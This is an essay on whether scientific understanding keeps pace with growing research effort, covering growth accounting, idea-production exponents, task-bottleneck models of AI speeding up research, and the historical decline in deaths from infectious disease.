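# How much better understanding gets as research effort grows: disease, economics and the prospects for AI reasoning

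## What it means for understanding to keep pace with research effort

Research effort is the amount of resources people put into finding things out, usually measured as the number of researchers, or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that research effort in the United States rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Far more people study disease and the economy than did a century ago, but much of the disagreement about whether anyone understands these subjects correspondingly better is about what "better" and "correspondingly" mean.

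If AI systems come to do much of the reasoning in research, the thinking devoted to a disease or a recession could grow a thousandfold in years rather than generations. Had understanding grown in proportion to effort so far, we could expect an enormous gain from such an increase. If twenty times as many researchers have only kept progress at its old pace, each unit of extra thinking adds much less, though enough of it could still matter.

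### Papers, understanding and results

People use the word "progress" for research output (papers, patents, completed trials), for understanding (explaining and predicting correctly) and for results in the world, such as longer lives or fewer slumps. Any one of these can improve without the others. Imagine a kidney disease common in one town. Fifty laboratories publish papers on the same blood marker, but nobody can explain or predict the illness any better than before. Then one short paper greatly improves understanding by identifying the cause, a metal that the town's old pipes release into the drinking water. Patients still keep dying until the town replaces the pipes. If the town had happened to replace them earlier to stop leaks, deaths would have fallen without the doctors knowing why.

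Papers are the easiest of these to count but a poor guide to the rest. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an OECD-published review of the evidence, Matt Clancy notes that the yearly number of papers grew rapidly over the last century mostly because the number of authors did. Papers per author stayed stable through the 20th century and have risen slightly since. This establishes only that researchers write at a steady rate, although measuring progress by papers would suggest that science has kept pace with effort almost perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) points out that counts of papers and citations don't reflect what the papers claim, so a paper that sends a field in the wrong direction can score as well as one that sends it in the right one. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested that the number of important publications is only the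 square root of the total, so a hundred times as many papers would contain ten times as many important ones, but the Encyclopedia describes this only as an alleged regularity.

### What philosophers count as progress

Philosophers of science have tried to define a step forward in knowledge, and their answers point to different measures.

Alexander Bird argues that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which requires claims to be both true and justified. The natural way to measure it would be to count well-established findings, such as confirmed causes of a disease. His account has trouble with cases like astronomy, which plainly improved from Ptolemy through Copernicus to Kepler although none of their theories was fully true.

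The truthlikeness account, which goes back to Karl Popper, handles such cases better. It counts a step as progress if the new theory is closer to the truth than the old one, even when both are false. This favours measuring how far a forecast, or an estimate of a drug's effect, is from the true value. But learning something true can sometimes move a belief further from the truth. For example, someone who believes that there are 9 or 20 planets, and then learns (correctly) that there are 8 or 20, will conclude that there are 20 and end up further from the truth than before.

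Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan instead measured progress by problems solved. Laudan weighted solved problems by importance and subtracted the difficulties that a theory leaves or creates. This approach suggests keeping a list of the illnesses doctors can treat or the questions economists can settle. But it is hard to know what counts as one problem. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which counts as one solution, or as infinitely many if each position of the planet is a separate problem. Bird adds that false solutions would count too. His example is Nicole Oresme, who believed in the fourteenth century that hot goat's blood could split diamonds.

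Finally, Finnur Dellsén's "noetic" account defines progress as greater understanding. His early version defined understanding as a grasp of how to explain and predict correctly. In *The Noetic Approach*, he argues that science progresses when it makes information publicly available that enables the relevant members of society to understand more. On this account, the measures to use are predictive accuracy and explanations that survive testing. Spurious correlations would add to knowledge without adding to understanding. Bird objects that cataloguing stars looks like progress even if it doesn't add to understanding.

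On most of these accounts, longer lives and bigger harvests are possible consequences of scientific progress, not part of it. Some pragmatists disagree and define progress by the capacity to predict and control. This distinction matters because nearly all of the best available numbers measure such results.

### The accounting of growth

The best-known numbers come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the version of the 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published. Their starting point is an accounting identity:

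growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. This is true by definition, but the data can test a common assumption in growth theory, that research productivity stays constant. If it did, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at the same percentage rate for ever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

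The "number of researchers" here is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. Clancy illustrates this with an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. This measure counts spending on equipment as well as people, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits if they earn less.

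For the whole economy, the measure of progress is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that economists cannot put down to more labour or more capital. For computer chips it is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. For crops it is the yield per acre. The working paper by Bloom and colleagues has these results:

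| Field and period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | −5.1% |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | −9.9% |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall | −6.2% |
| Soybeans, seed research | 23-fold | 19-fold fall | −7.3% |
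| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall | −4.4% |
| Wheat, seed research | 6.1-fold | 12-fold fall | −6.1% |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold fall | −3.3% |
| Cotton, seed research | 11-fold | 3.8-fold fall | −3.4% |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | about 1.7-fold rise | +1.3% |

Most of the economy-wide fall comes from the rise in research effort, while slower TFP growth contributes less than a factor of two. On these figures, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The result can depend heavily on which research one counts. For cotton, counting work on herbicides and pesticides as well as work on seeds turns a fall into a rise.

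The estimated fall in research productivity across the chip industry also varies, from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' research is included and how it is weighted. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, is the most thorough critique. It starts from the 8-fold figure and adds three assumptions: that half of the remaining research had nothing to do with chip density, that the average researcher became a quarter as productive as talent moved to software, and that ageing companies made everyone half as effective. Together, these turn the fall into a twofold rise. But Guzey, Rischel and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant, and their adjustment for talent partly repeats what weighting by wages already does. The exercise gives good reason to distrust the exact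 size of the fall, but less reason to doubt that productivity fell.

A deeper objection is that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. Steam power, electricity and semiconductors may each run into diminishing returns while inventors keep opening new fields. Studies of single fields would then show declining research productivity everywhere, even if research as a whole were as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues answer with the economy-wide figure, since TFP should capture new fields along with old ones. This answer depends heavily on TFP, and Guzey and colleagues argue that TFP is too poor a measure of technological progress to support it. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16%. Italy's TFP was higher in 1970 than in 2019, although its income per person doubled.

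This seems right, since a measure that falls in a recession is a poor gauge of a decade's inventions, and the economy-wide estimate is probably the least reliable of the set. But Clancy also points to company data. In China, Germany and the United States, firms need more and more research to raise their sales, staff or market value by a given percentage. These data aren't tied to one technology, because a firm can profit from any kind of invention, though sales also rise for reasons unrelated to research, such as entry into a larger market.

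### Equal percentages or equal steps

All the figures in the table depend on defining steady progress as growth by the same percentage each year. One could equally define it as growth by the same amount each year.

Clancy uses American corn to show the difference between measuring growth in percentages and in absolute amounts. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a fairly constant 1.5 bushels per acre per year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150, while agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant. In percentages, growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%, so the same effort was achieving less, but in bushels it was achieving about as much each year as before.

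For chips, the change in research productivity depends heavily on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the yearly addition of transistors was 1,155,546 times greater in 2014 than in 1971. Research effort rose 18-fold, so productivity rose 64,197-fold by this measure. If progress is measured as percentage growth, productivity fell 18-fold on the same data.

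Bloom and colleagues prefer percentages partly because growth theory defines an idea as a proportional improvement, so that a steady flow of ideas yields steady exponential growth. They acknowledge that this is "clearly just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Michael Webb, one of the four authors, gives a more physical argument, which Scott Alexander reports in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a 2018 Slate Star Codex post about a conference on the paper. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This argument is persuasive for chips but doesn't apply to everything, and Bloom and colleagues themselves switch to counting years for life expectancy. Guzey and colleagues fairly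 object that crop yields also grew roughly linearly, yet Bloom and colleagues still measured them in percentages.

Measuring progress in equal steps rather than percentages matters less than the chip example suggests. If corn yields rose by equal steps while seed research grew 23-fold, then each unit of research added fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage. The same is true of TFP, which by Guzey and colleagues' own reading grew in a straight line from 1950 to 2014, while research effort multiplied. Switching to equal steps reverses the conclusion for chips, because the steps themselves grew enormously. For corn and for the economy as a whole, it only makes the decline gentler, unless one also counts effort differently, as Clancy's example does.

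### Whether steady growth is the normal pattern

Alexander argues in the same Slate Star Codex post that falling research productivity is what anyone should have expected, and that constant progress from exponentially rising effort should be the default assumption. He considers what would have happened if progress had kept pace with effort. American economic growth has a long-run trend of about 2% a year. Had it risen in proportion to a 25-fold increase in researchers, it would now be about 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018. Similarly, if ten founders of psychology made ten discoveries worth a textbook page each, a hundred thousand psychologists should now be making a hundred thousand such discoveries in a generation. He finds the same pattern outside science. The world had two local marathons in 1900 and has over 800 today, but records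 have not fallen any faster.

Alexander's explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. One man experimenting with urine discovered phosphorus in 1669, while discovering element 117 took a reactor, accelerators in two countries and a worldwide team of theorists. He rejects two other explanations, that only a few geniuses matter and that universities have got worse, because the pattern goes back to ancient Greece and also appears in sport.

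The examples rule out strict proportionality, but they don't establish that constant growth is the natural outcome, because many outcomes lie between the two. Nobody would have found it absurd if 25 times as many researchers had raised economic growth from 2% to 4%. Alexander himself admits that his reasoning sounds a little like an appeal to how God would have designed the universe. How much a sudden abundance of thinking from AI would speed up progress depends on where the true relationship falls in that range, and finding out requires estimated exponents rather than thought experiments.

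### What researchers agree on

Clancy's review of work up to 2022 finds more consensus than the heated debate suggests. Across many measures, with few exceptions, technology improves at a constant percentage rate only if research effort keeps growing.

Measures of science as a whole mostly point the same way. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years, but the share is now closer to half. Papers and patents increasingly cite older work. The variety of phrases in paper titles, a rough proxy for how many distinct ideas a field is exploring, grew for most of the 20th century and began to shrink after 2005. None of these is strong evidence alone, because prize committees may have a longer queue of deserving work and citation habits change. They also don't show whether scientists explain or predict anything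 more accurately, which is what understanding requires. Evidence of that has to come from particular fields, where researchers can check forecasts against outcomes and measure the effects of treatments.

There is still disagreement about what the pattern means. Clancy does not conclude that ideas are literally harder to find, because nobody has managed to count ideas. Nor does he conclude that technology has stagnated, since growing effort has at least partly made up for falling productivity. He also leaves the cause open. Each further proportional gain may simply be harder to make, as Alexander believes. But companies have also cut back on basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and universities reward citations more than they used to. How much each cause contributes matters for AI, because AI systems doing research would not age or need tenure but would still face any difficulty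 inherent in the problems themselves.

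## How the return on more, faster or better thinking is calculated

Economists who want to work out what extra research effort will achieve usually start from an idea production function, a formula that links effort and the existing level of technology to the rate of progress. The standard version goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, who later worked with Bloom on the growth accounting:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

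Here A is the level already reached, for example the productivity of an economy or the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace. Most of the disagreement is about the two exponents.

λ is the duplication exponent, which describes how far extra simultaneous effort adds to progress. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ at 0.5, doubling their number speeds progress up by 41%, and multiplying it by 100 speeds it up tenfold, because some researchers repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.

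β, the difficulty exponent, describes how fast further proportional gains get harder as A rises. If β is 0, research productivity stays constant, which is the assumption in growth theory that Bloom and colleagues tested. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount to A every year, as in Clancy's example of American corn. At higher values even the yearly amounts shrink, and at negative values progress makes further progress easier. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the economists' nicknames for the two effects, "stepping on toes" for λ and "fishing out" for β.

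### Progress depends on accumulated effort

The formula gives the pace at one moment. To find out how far research gets over several years, one has to add up the yearly progress, which is awkward because A appears on both sides. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, solve this by moving all the terms with A to the left. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so multiplying both sides by A^β gives

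A^(β−1) · dA/dt = α · S^λ

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β rises. Summing over the years from 0 to T then gives

A(T)^β − A(0)^β = α · β · (sum of S^λ over those years)

We can call S^λ effective effort. A^β rises in proportion to the total effective effort since the start, regardless of which years the effort came in. But the same number of researcher-years can supply different amounts of effective effort, depending on how many people work at the same time. With λ at 0.5, one researcher working for 100 years supplies 100 units, while 100 researchers working for one year supply only 10.

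### A hundredfold jump in effort

Suppose research effort has long grown by 4% a year, then jumps 100-fold and stays at that level. A natural unit for the gain is the baseline year, which is the progress a calendar year would have brought if effort had kept growing at 4%.

If λ = 0.5 and the effective effort of the year before the jump counts as one unit, each year after the jump supplies 100^0.5 = 10 units. On the old path, effective effort would have grown by 2% a year (half of 4%) and taken about 9 years to supply 10 units, so the first year after the jump equals about 9 baseline years. Ten years supply 100 units, which would have taken about 55 years on the old path. With λ = 1, ten years supply 1,000 units, but effective effort on the old path also grows faster, by 4% a year, and would have supplied the same total in about 93 years.

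In general, if n is the old growth rate of effort and T the number of years since the jump,

baseline years = ln(1 + 100^λ · λ · n · T) / (λ · n)

| λ | Baseline years in the first year | Baseline years in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 78 |
| 1 | 40 | 93 |

The logarithm makes the gains fade quickly. With λ = 1, research starts at 100 times its old pace, but after ten years it adds only about 2.4 baseline years per calendar year, because the old path was speeding up and each later baseline year contains more effort than the one before. For the same reason, λ matters a great deal for the first year, when the gain is 3 or 40 baseline years depending on its value, and less for the first decade. If effort kept growing by 4% a year after the jump, the lead over the old path would settle at about 115 years whatever λ is, since effort growing at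 that rate takes that long to rise 100-fold.

β doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both paths equally. Whatever β is, the same accumulated effective effort leads to the same A, so the only question is how long each path takes to accumulate it.

β does determine how much progress a baseline year contains. After a long period of steady growth, A rises by λ · n/β a year. Take λ = 1 and the values of β that Bloom and colleagues estimate, 3.4 for the American economy and 0.2 for chip density. The same 93 baseline years would then triple the economy's productivity, and multiply the number of transistors on a chip by more than 100 million. The second figure is not a forecast, as the equation contains no physical limits, but it does illustrate that "93 years of progress" can mean very different things in different fields.

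The calculation so far covers only more thinking, meaning more researchers working at once. Faster thinking fits into the same equation but avoids the duplication penalty. If the whole research process, including experiments, ran 100 times faster, a calendar year would contain 100 years of work at the old level of effort. With λ = 0.5, this would bring 55 baseline years of progress in the first year, instead of the 9 from having 100 times as many researchers. Better thinking has the same effect if it makes each researcher achieve 100 times as much without increasing duplication, because it multiplies α. AI could plausibly offer a mixture of all three, so a λ estimated from numbers of human researchers may understate what AI adds.

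### How well anyone knows the exponents

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by assuming that λ is 1 and dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A. For chips this is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy as a whole it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though β is much lower for chips, because chip makers put in so much extra effort and raised A so quickly that even a small β led to a large fall.

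Erdil and colleagues try to estimate both exponents from the data. The table lists their results alongside the earlier ones. A single number in brackets is a standard error, and two numbers are a 90% range.

| Field | λ | β | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | assumed to be 1 | 3.4 | Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy | 1.33 (0.82) | 5.42 (2.51) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Chip density | assumed to be 1 | 0.2 | Bloom and colleagues |
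| Corn, seed research | assumed to be 1 | 7.2 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Wheat, seed research | assumed to be 1 | 6.8 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Cotton, seed research | assumed to be 1 | 2.5 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Sales of listed companies | assumed to be 1 | 1.1 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Chess software | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.48 (0.07) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) | Erdil and colleagues |
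| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) | Erdil and colleagues |

The estimates of λ for the economy are so imprecise because research effort and productivity both grew fairly steadily. When both grow at constant rates, the data are only enough to estimate the ratio λ/β, which equals the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of effort. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, giving a ratio of about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits this just as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. But if research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, productivity would grow by about 176% over the following decade with the first pair of values and by about 82% with the second.

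The two series have a correlation of 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data give only about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent observations would. They can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, the estimate of λ was negative in six.

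This objection is a serious one to using the economy-wide figures to predict the effect of AI, because the number of baseline years depends on the exponent λ, and the history of the American economy is roughly consistent with any value of λ that people find plausible. The objection doesn't show that research is useless, and there are good reasons outside these data to think that research drives productivity.

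Chess software gives a much more precise answer. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measure progress by how much less computing the program needs to play at a given level, using 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024, and they measure effort by the number of tests completed per day. Effort varied more independently of progress than it does in the economy, so they can estimate λ and β separately. Their estimate of λ is 0.39, and a λ of zero fits the data poorly (p = 0.004). However, developers may run more tests when the work looks promising, in which case progress would also be causing effort. Effort here is also measured in computer tests rather than hours of thought, so the estimate may reflect the value of extra experiments more than the value of extra thinking.

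For the remaining software fields in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only one estimate of overall progress per field and had to combine it with a broad prior guess. The resulting ranges for λ, from about 0.2 or 0.3 to about 6, are too wide to be very useful.

Older studies mostly put λ well below 1. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, list estimates of the exponent on research input that range from 0.10 to 0.85, with many between 0.1 and 0.5. However, several of these studies measure output in patents, so their exponents describe how many patents extra effort yields, which could differ a lot from how much it improves technology. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, reviewed such studies and noted that the results vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to assess. According to a summary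 by Erdil and colleagues, the review finds fairly strong diminishing returns to extra inputs.

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for setting λ to 1 anyway. Their measure of effort already allows for less talented recruits, so λ has to account only for duplication. Setting λ to 0.75 slows the fall in economy-wide research productivity from about 5% a year to about 4%, which doesn't change their conclusion. They also mention work that considers a λ above 1, since researchers can benefit from having more colleagues. These are good reasons when testing whether research productivity fell, but they are less helpful for predicting the effect of a sudden jump in research effort. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and a surge of AI research would be much closer to doubling within a year.

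A λ of about 0.5 seems a reasonable central guess for such a surge, but values from 0.25 to 1 are defensible. Across that range, the first year after a hundredfold jump brings 3 to 40 years of progress at the baseline rate.

### Effort has never meant thinking alone

Even the low end of that range is too optimistic as an estimate of what AI would add by thinking alone. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes equipment as well as people, so a hundredfold increase would mean 100 times as many laboratories, instruments, patients in trials and people to think about the results. These have mostly grown together, so the estimated exponents don't show what happens when only one of them grows.

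The measure of effort may also leave out some contributions. Erdil and colleagues point out that software may improve partly because researchers have more computing power for experiments, which data that count only researchers would miss. Discoveries in neighbouring fields can help too. Bloom and colleagues considered including the falling price of light but gave up, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they didn't know how to add up the relevant research. If the omitted inputs were growing at the same time, the calculation can overstate how much of the progress came from the counted researchers.

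Suppose a team spends six months of each year thinking and six months waiting for experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the team would finish projects twice as fast, and no further improvement in thinking would help. To calculate how much other inputs limit the gains from improving thinking alone, we need a model that treats thinking as one of several inputs.

### Research as a set of complementary tasks

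*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (not to be confused with Charles Jones), provides such a model. He aims to quantify what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called the "marginal returns to intelligence".

In the model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. The effect of better machines depends on what share of the tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

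The strength of the bottlenecks is a number θ, which determines how output on separate tasks combines into overall progress. If θ were 1, progress would follow the ordinary average, and a huge improvement on a few tasks would greatly increase overall progress. At θ = −1 it follows the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the tasks with low output. For example, if two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and output on one of them becomes unlimited, the ordinary average also becomes unlimited, but the harmonic mean only rises to 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, overall progress comes to depend only on the slowest task.

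Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives a harmonic mean, and assumes that machines account for one third of research spending. A simple way to get his results is to treat research as a series of tasks done one after another, so that their delays add up. If the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, tasks that take a third of the spending also cause a third of the delay.

If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, a third of the delay would disappear, making research 1.5 times as fast. The third of the budget that used to pay for machines could also go to the human tasks, speeding them up by another factor of 1.5. Research would then move at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the old pace. If AI does only half of the current machine tasks, and other machines, such as particle accelerators, don't improve, a sixth of the delay would disappear and research would be 1.2 × 1.2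 = 1.44 times as fast.

The multiples get much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks, half of the original delay remains, and the maximum pace is 2 × 2 = 4 times the old one. If they take over 90%, a fifteenth of the delay remains, and the maximum is 15 × 15 = 225 times the old pace.

The table adds the ceilings that the same equation gives for weaker and stronger bottlenecks.

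| Tasks on which machines become unlimitedly good | Share of spending on all other tasks | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ → −∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 3,375 | 225 | 15 |

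For most purposes, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones calculates that at θ = −1, research cannot speed up tenfold until machines take over roughly half of human research tasks, however good the machines are. If they take over 60% of those tasks, they must become about 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold speedup, and if they take over 80%, about 10 times as productive. But taking over tasks without getting better at them also achieves little. If machines currently do half of all tasks and take over the other half at their present average skill, research speeds up by a factor of 2.25.

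### What the numbers depend on

The figures of 4 and 225 assume that every machine improves without limit, including microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. It might be more natural to assume that AI becomes unlimitedly good at the human tasks it takes over while existing equipment stays the same. Jones doesn't work out this case, but under his equation the ceiling falls from 4 to 1.44 if AI takes over 25% of human tasks, and from 225 to 6.25 if it takes over 90%. Even if AI took over all human tasks, including the manual ones, research would be at most 9 times as fast on these assumptions, because the equipment would still cause a third of the original delay.

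The one-third share comes from American and OECD statistics, in which labour makes up about two thirds of research spending. Jones acknowledges that much of the remainder pays for buildings and materials, which AI can't obviously replace. The right share also varies by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, few other tasks may be left to act as bottlenecks. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments.

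In an earlier study of teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones found that θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. They measured how team members' contributions combine, so applying the result to people and machines is an extrapolation. Jones supports it with examples of machines that have already improved research tasks enormously. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of economics has not improved by nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes have likewise vastly extended human senses.

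These examples make a θ near 1 very hard to believe. They don't distinguish well between −0.5 and −2, because an enormous improvement on a small share of tasks has little effect at either value. The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks. If thinking became nearly free, researchers might redesign their work to need fewer of the slow steps, for instance by planning experiments more carefully, and the bottlenecks would then be weaker than we would estimate from past data. The bottlenecks could also be stronger, since new tools often create new tasks for people. In a talk for the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones compares research to walking down a long hallway of closed doors. AI may be very good at suggesting which doors to open, but he points out that choosing a direction is often only the beginning of a project.

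The model also assumes that the budget and prices stay fixed. In the case with 90% automation, the laboratory spends its whole budget on the last tenth of the human tasks, 15 times as much as it spent on them before. This buys 15 times as much work only if wages stay the same and enough qualified people are available. The model also has no duplication penalty, so doubling the budget doubles the pace. If a λ of 0.5 applied to the combined output of all the tasks, each multiple would fall to its square root, so 225 would become 15, 4 would become 2, and 2.25 would become 1.5.

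All these multiples are short-run. They measure the change in pace when the machines improve, before the extra progress has made further progress harder. The model includes this effect through φ, which equals 1 − β. Jones notes that wherever φ is below 1, as the evidence suggests for both chips and the economy, exponential growth will speed up less in the long run than at first. Under the idea production function, if the budget keeps growing by 4% a year and λ = 1, a one-time acceleration of 2.25 times eventually puts progress about 20 years ahead of the baseline, and growth returns to its old rate.

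Jones argues that AI could be hugely important without a tenfold acceleration, since raising economic growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years. The arithmetic is correct, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.44. But a single improvement in AI that makes research 1.44 times as fast would not keep growth at 2.6% for 150 years. That would take further improvements in AI, or faster growth in research effort, throughout the period.

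Jones adds that the same averaging happens twice for the economy as a whole, because overall productivity depends most on the industries that improve slowly. Even a 225-fold acceleration of research in one field would add little to overall growth if the rest of the economy carried on as before.

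## Deaths from infection, cancer and heart disease since 1850

Governments have recorded deaths for more than 150 years, so medicine offers a longer test of what research achieves than chips or corn. Until about 1950, most of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths from infectious disease, which few people studied. Since then, far more researchers have worked on cancer and heart disease, yet life expectancy has risen more slowly. According to Bloom and colleagues, it rose in the United States by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the 20th century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950.

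Part of this slowdown, which looks like diminishing returns, arises because an equally good medical advance adds less to life expectancy once most people die old. Saving a two-year-old from diphtheria adds perhaps 60 years of life, while saving a 75-year-old from a heart attack adds about ten. However, Oeppen and Vaupel, whom Bloom and colleagues cite, found that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840 onwards. Research effort grew enormously over that time, so the gain per researcher still fell. That fall is evidence about understanding only to the extent that the gains came from research.

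### What a few investigators established about infection

In 1854, the London doctor John Snow compared cholera deaths among houses in the same districts that bought water from two different companies. One company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while the other still drew from the dirty stretch of the Thames. In the first weeks of that year's epidemic, there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with the dirty water, compared with 37 per 10,000 supplied with the cleaner water. Snow didn't know what in the water caused cholera, but his evidence showed how to avoid it.

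Louis Pasteur in France and Robert Koch in Germany then established that particular microbes cause particular diseases. Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 and the cholera bacterium soon after. Smallpox vaccination was already decades old, and Pasteur added a rabies vaccine in 1885. Doctors began treating diphtheria with antitoxin in the 1890s and vaccinating against it in the 1920s. Drugs that kill bacteria inside the body came last, with the sulfonamides in the 1930s and penicillin and streptomycin in the 1940s. Many people contributed to this work, but far fewer than work in biomedicine today.

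Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999) found in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century* that infections killed 797 Americans per 100,000 in 1900, about 280 in 1937 and 36 in 1980. The rate fell fastest between 1938 and 1952, by about 8% a year, as the new drugs spread. But roughly two thirds of the decline had already happened by 1937, when doctors could cure very few infections.

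### How much of the fall knowledge explains

Thomas McKeown, a British professor of social medicine, concluded from this kind of timing that medicine had contributed little to the decline. He argued by elimination in *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976). Most of the fall in English and Welsh death rates since the mid-19th century came from fewer deaths from infectious disease. Tuberculosis, the largest contributor, had become much rarer long before streptomycin, and he calculated that the drug accounted for only about 3% of the total fall in tuberculosis deaths. Cleaner water couldn't explain much either, because infections spread through water and food made up only about a fifth of the overall decline. Airborne infections made up about two fifths, and there was no effective way to prevent people from inhaling them. McKeown thought the remaining explanation was better nutrition, which helped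 people survive the infections they still caught.

McKeown's argument that drugs did not cause most of the decline has held up well, but his argument that better food did is weaker, because he had little direct evidence for it. Simon Szreter argued in *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline* (1988) that McKeown had also misread the death certificates. As deaths from tuberculosis fell, deaths that doctors attributed to bronchitis and pneumonia rose, so airborne disease as a whole declined later and less than McKeown believed. Szreter gave more of the credit to town councils that paid for sewers, clean water and better housing.

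*Fatal Years* (1991), Samuel Preston and Michael Haines's study of American child deaths around 1900, found that doctors' children died only slightly less often than the average child, even though they were well fed and had all the medical attention available. A generation later, when doctors knew to sterilise bottles and isolate the sick, their children had a large advantage. This change is hard to explain without the new knowledge, since doctors were already comfortable in 1900. If nutrition and income were the main cause of the fall in deaths, rich people should have been much safer than poor people well before anyone understood infection.

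Preston had earlier compared whole countries in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975). People in richer countries live longer, but between the 1930s and the 1960s life expectancy rose at every level of income. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy over those decades. The other 75–90% was a remainder, like the one McKeown had interpreted, and it included anything that had changed apart from income, as well as vaccines, insecticides and antibiotics.

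In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller tried to measure directly how much clean water reduced deaths in 13 large American cities. The cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so if clean water saved lives, each city's death rate should have fallen when its own treatment began. Cutler and Miller concluded that clean water explained nearly half of the fall in the cities' total mortality between 1900 and 1936, and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

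For years this was the best evidence that applied science had produced the decline. Then *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) repeated the analysis with 25 cities and a few more years of data, and added sewage treatment and rules for clean milk. It still found that filtration reduced typhoid, and that it lowered infant mortality by roughly a tenth, but none of the measures contributed substantially to the fall in total mortality.

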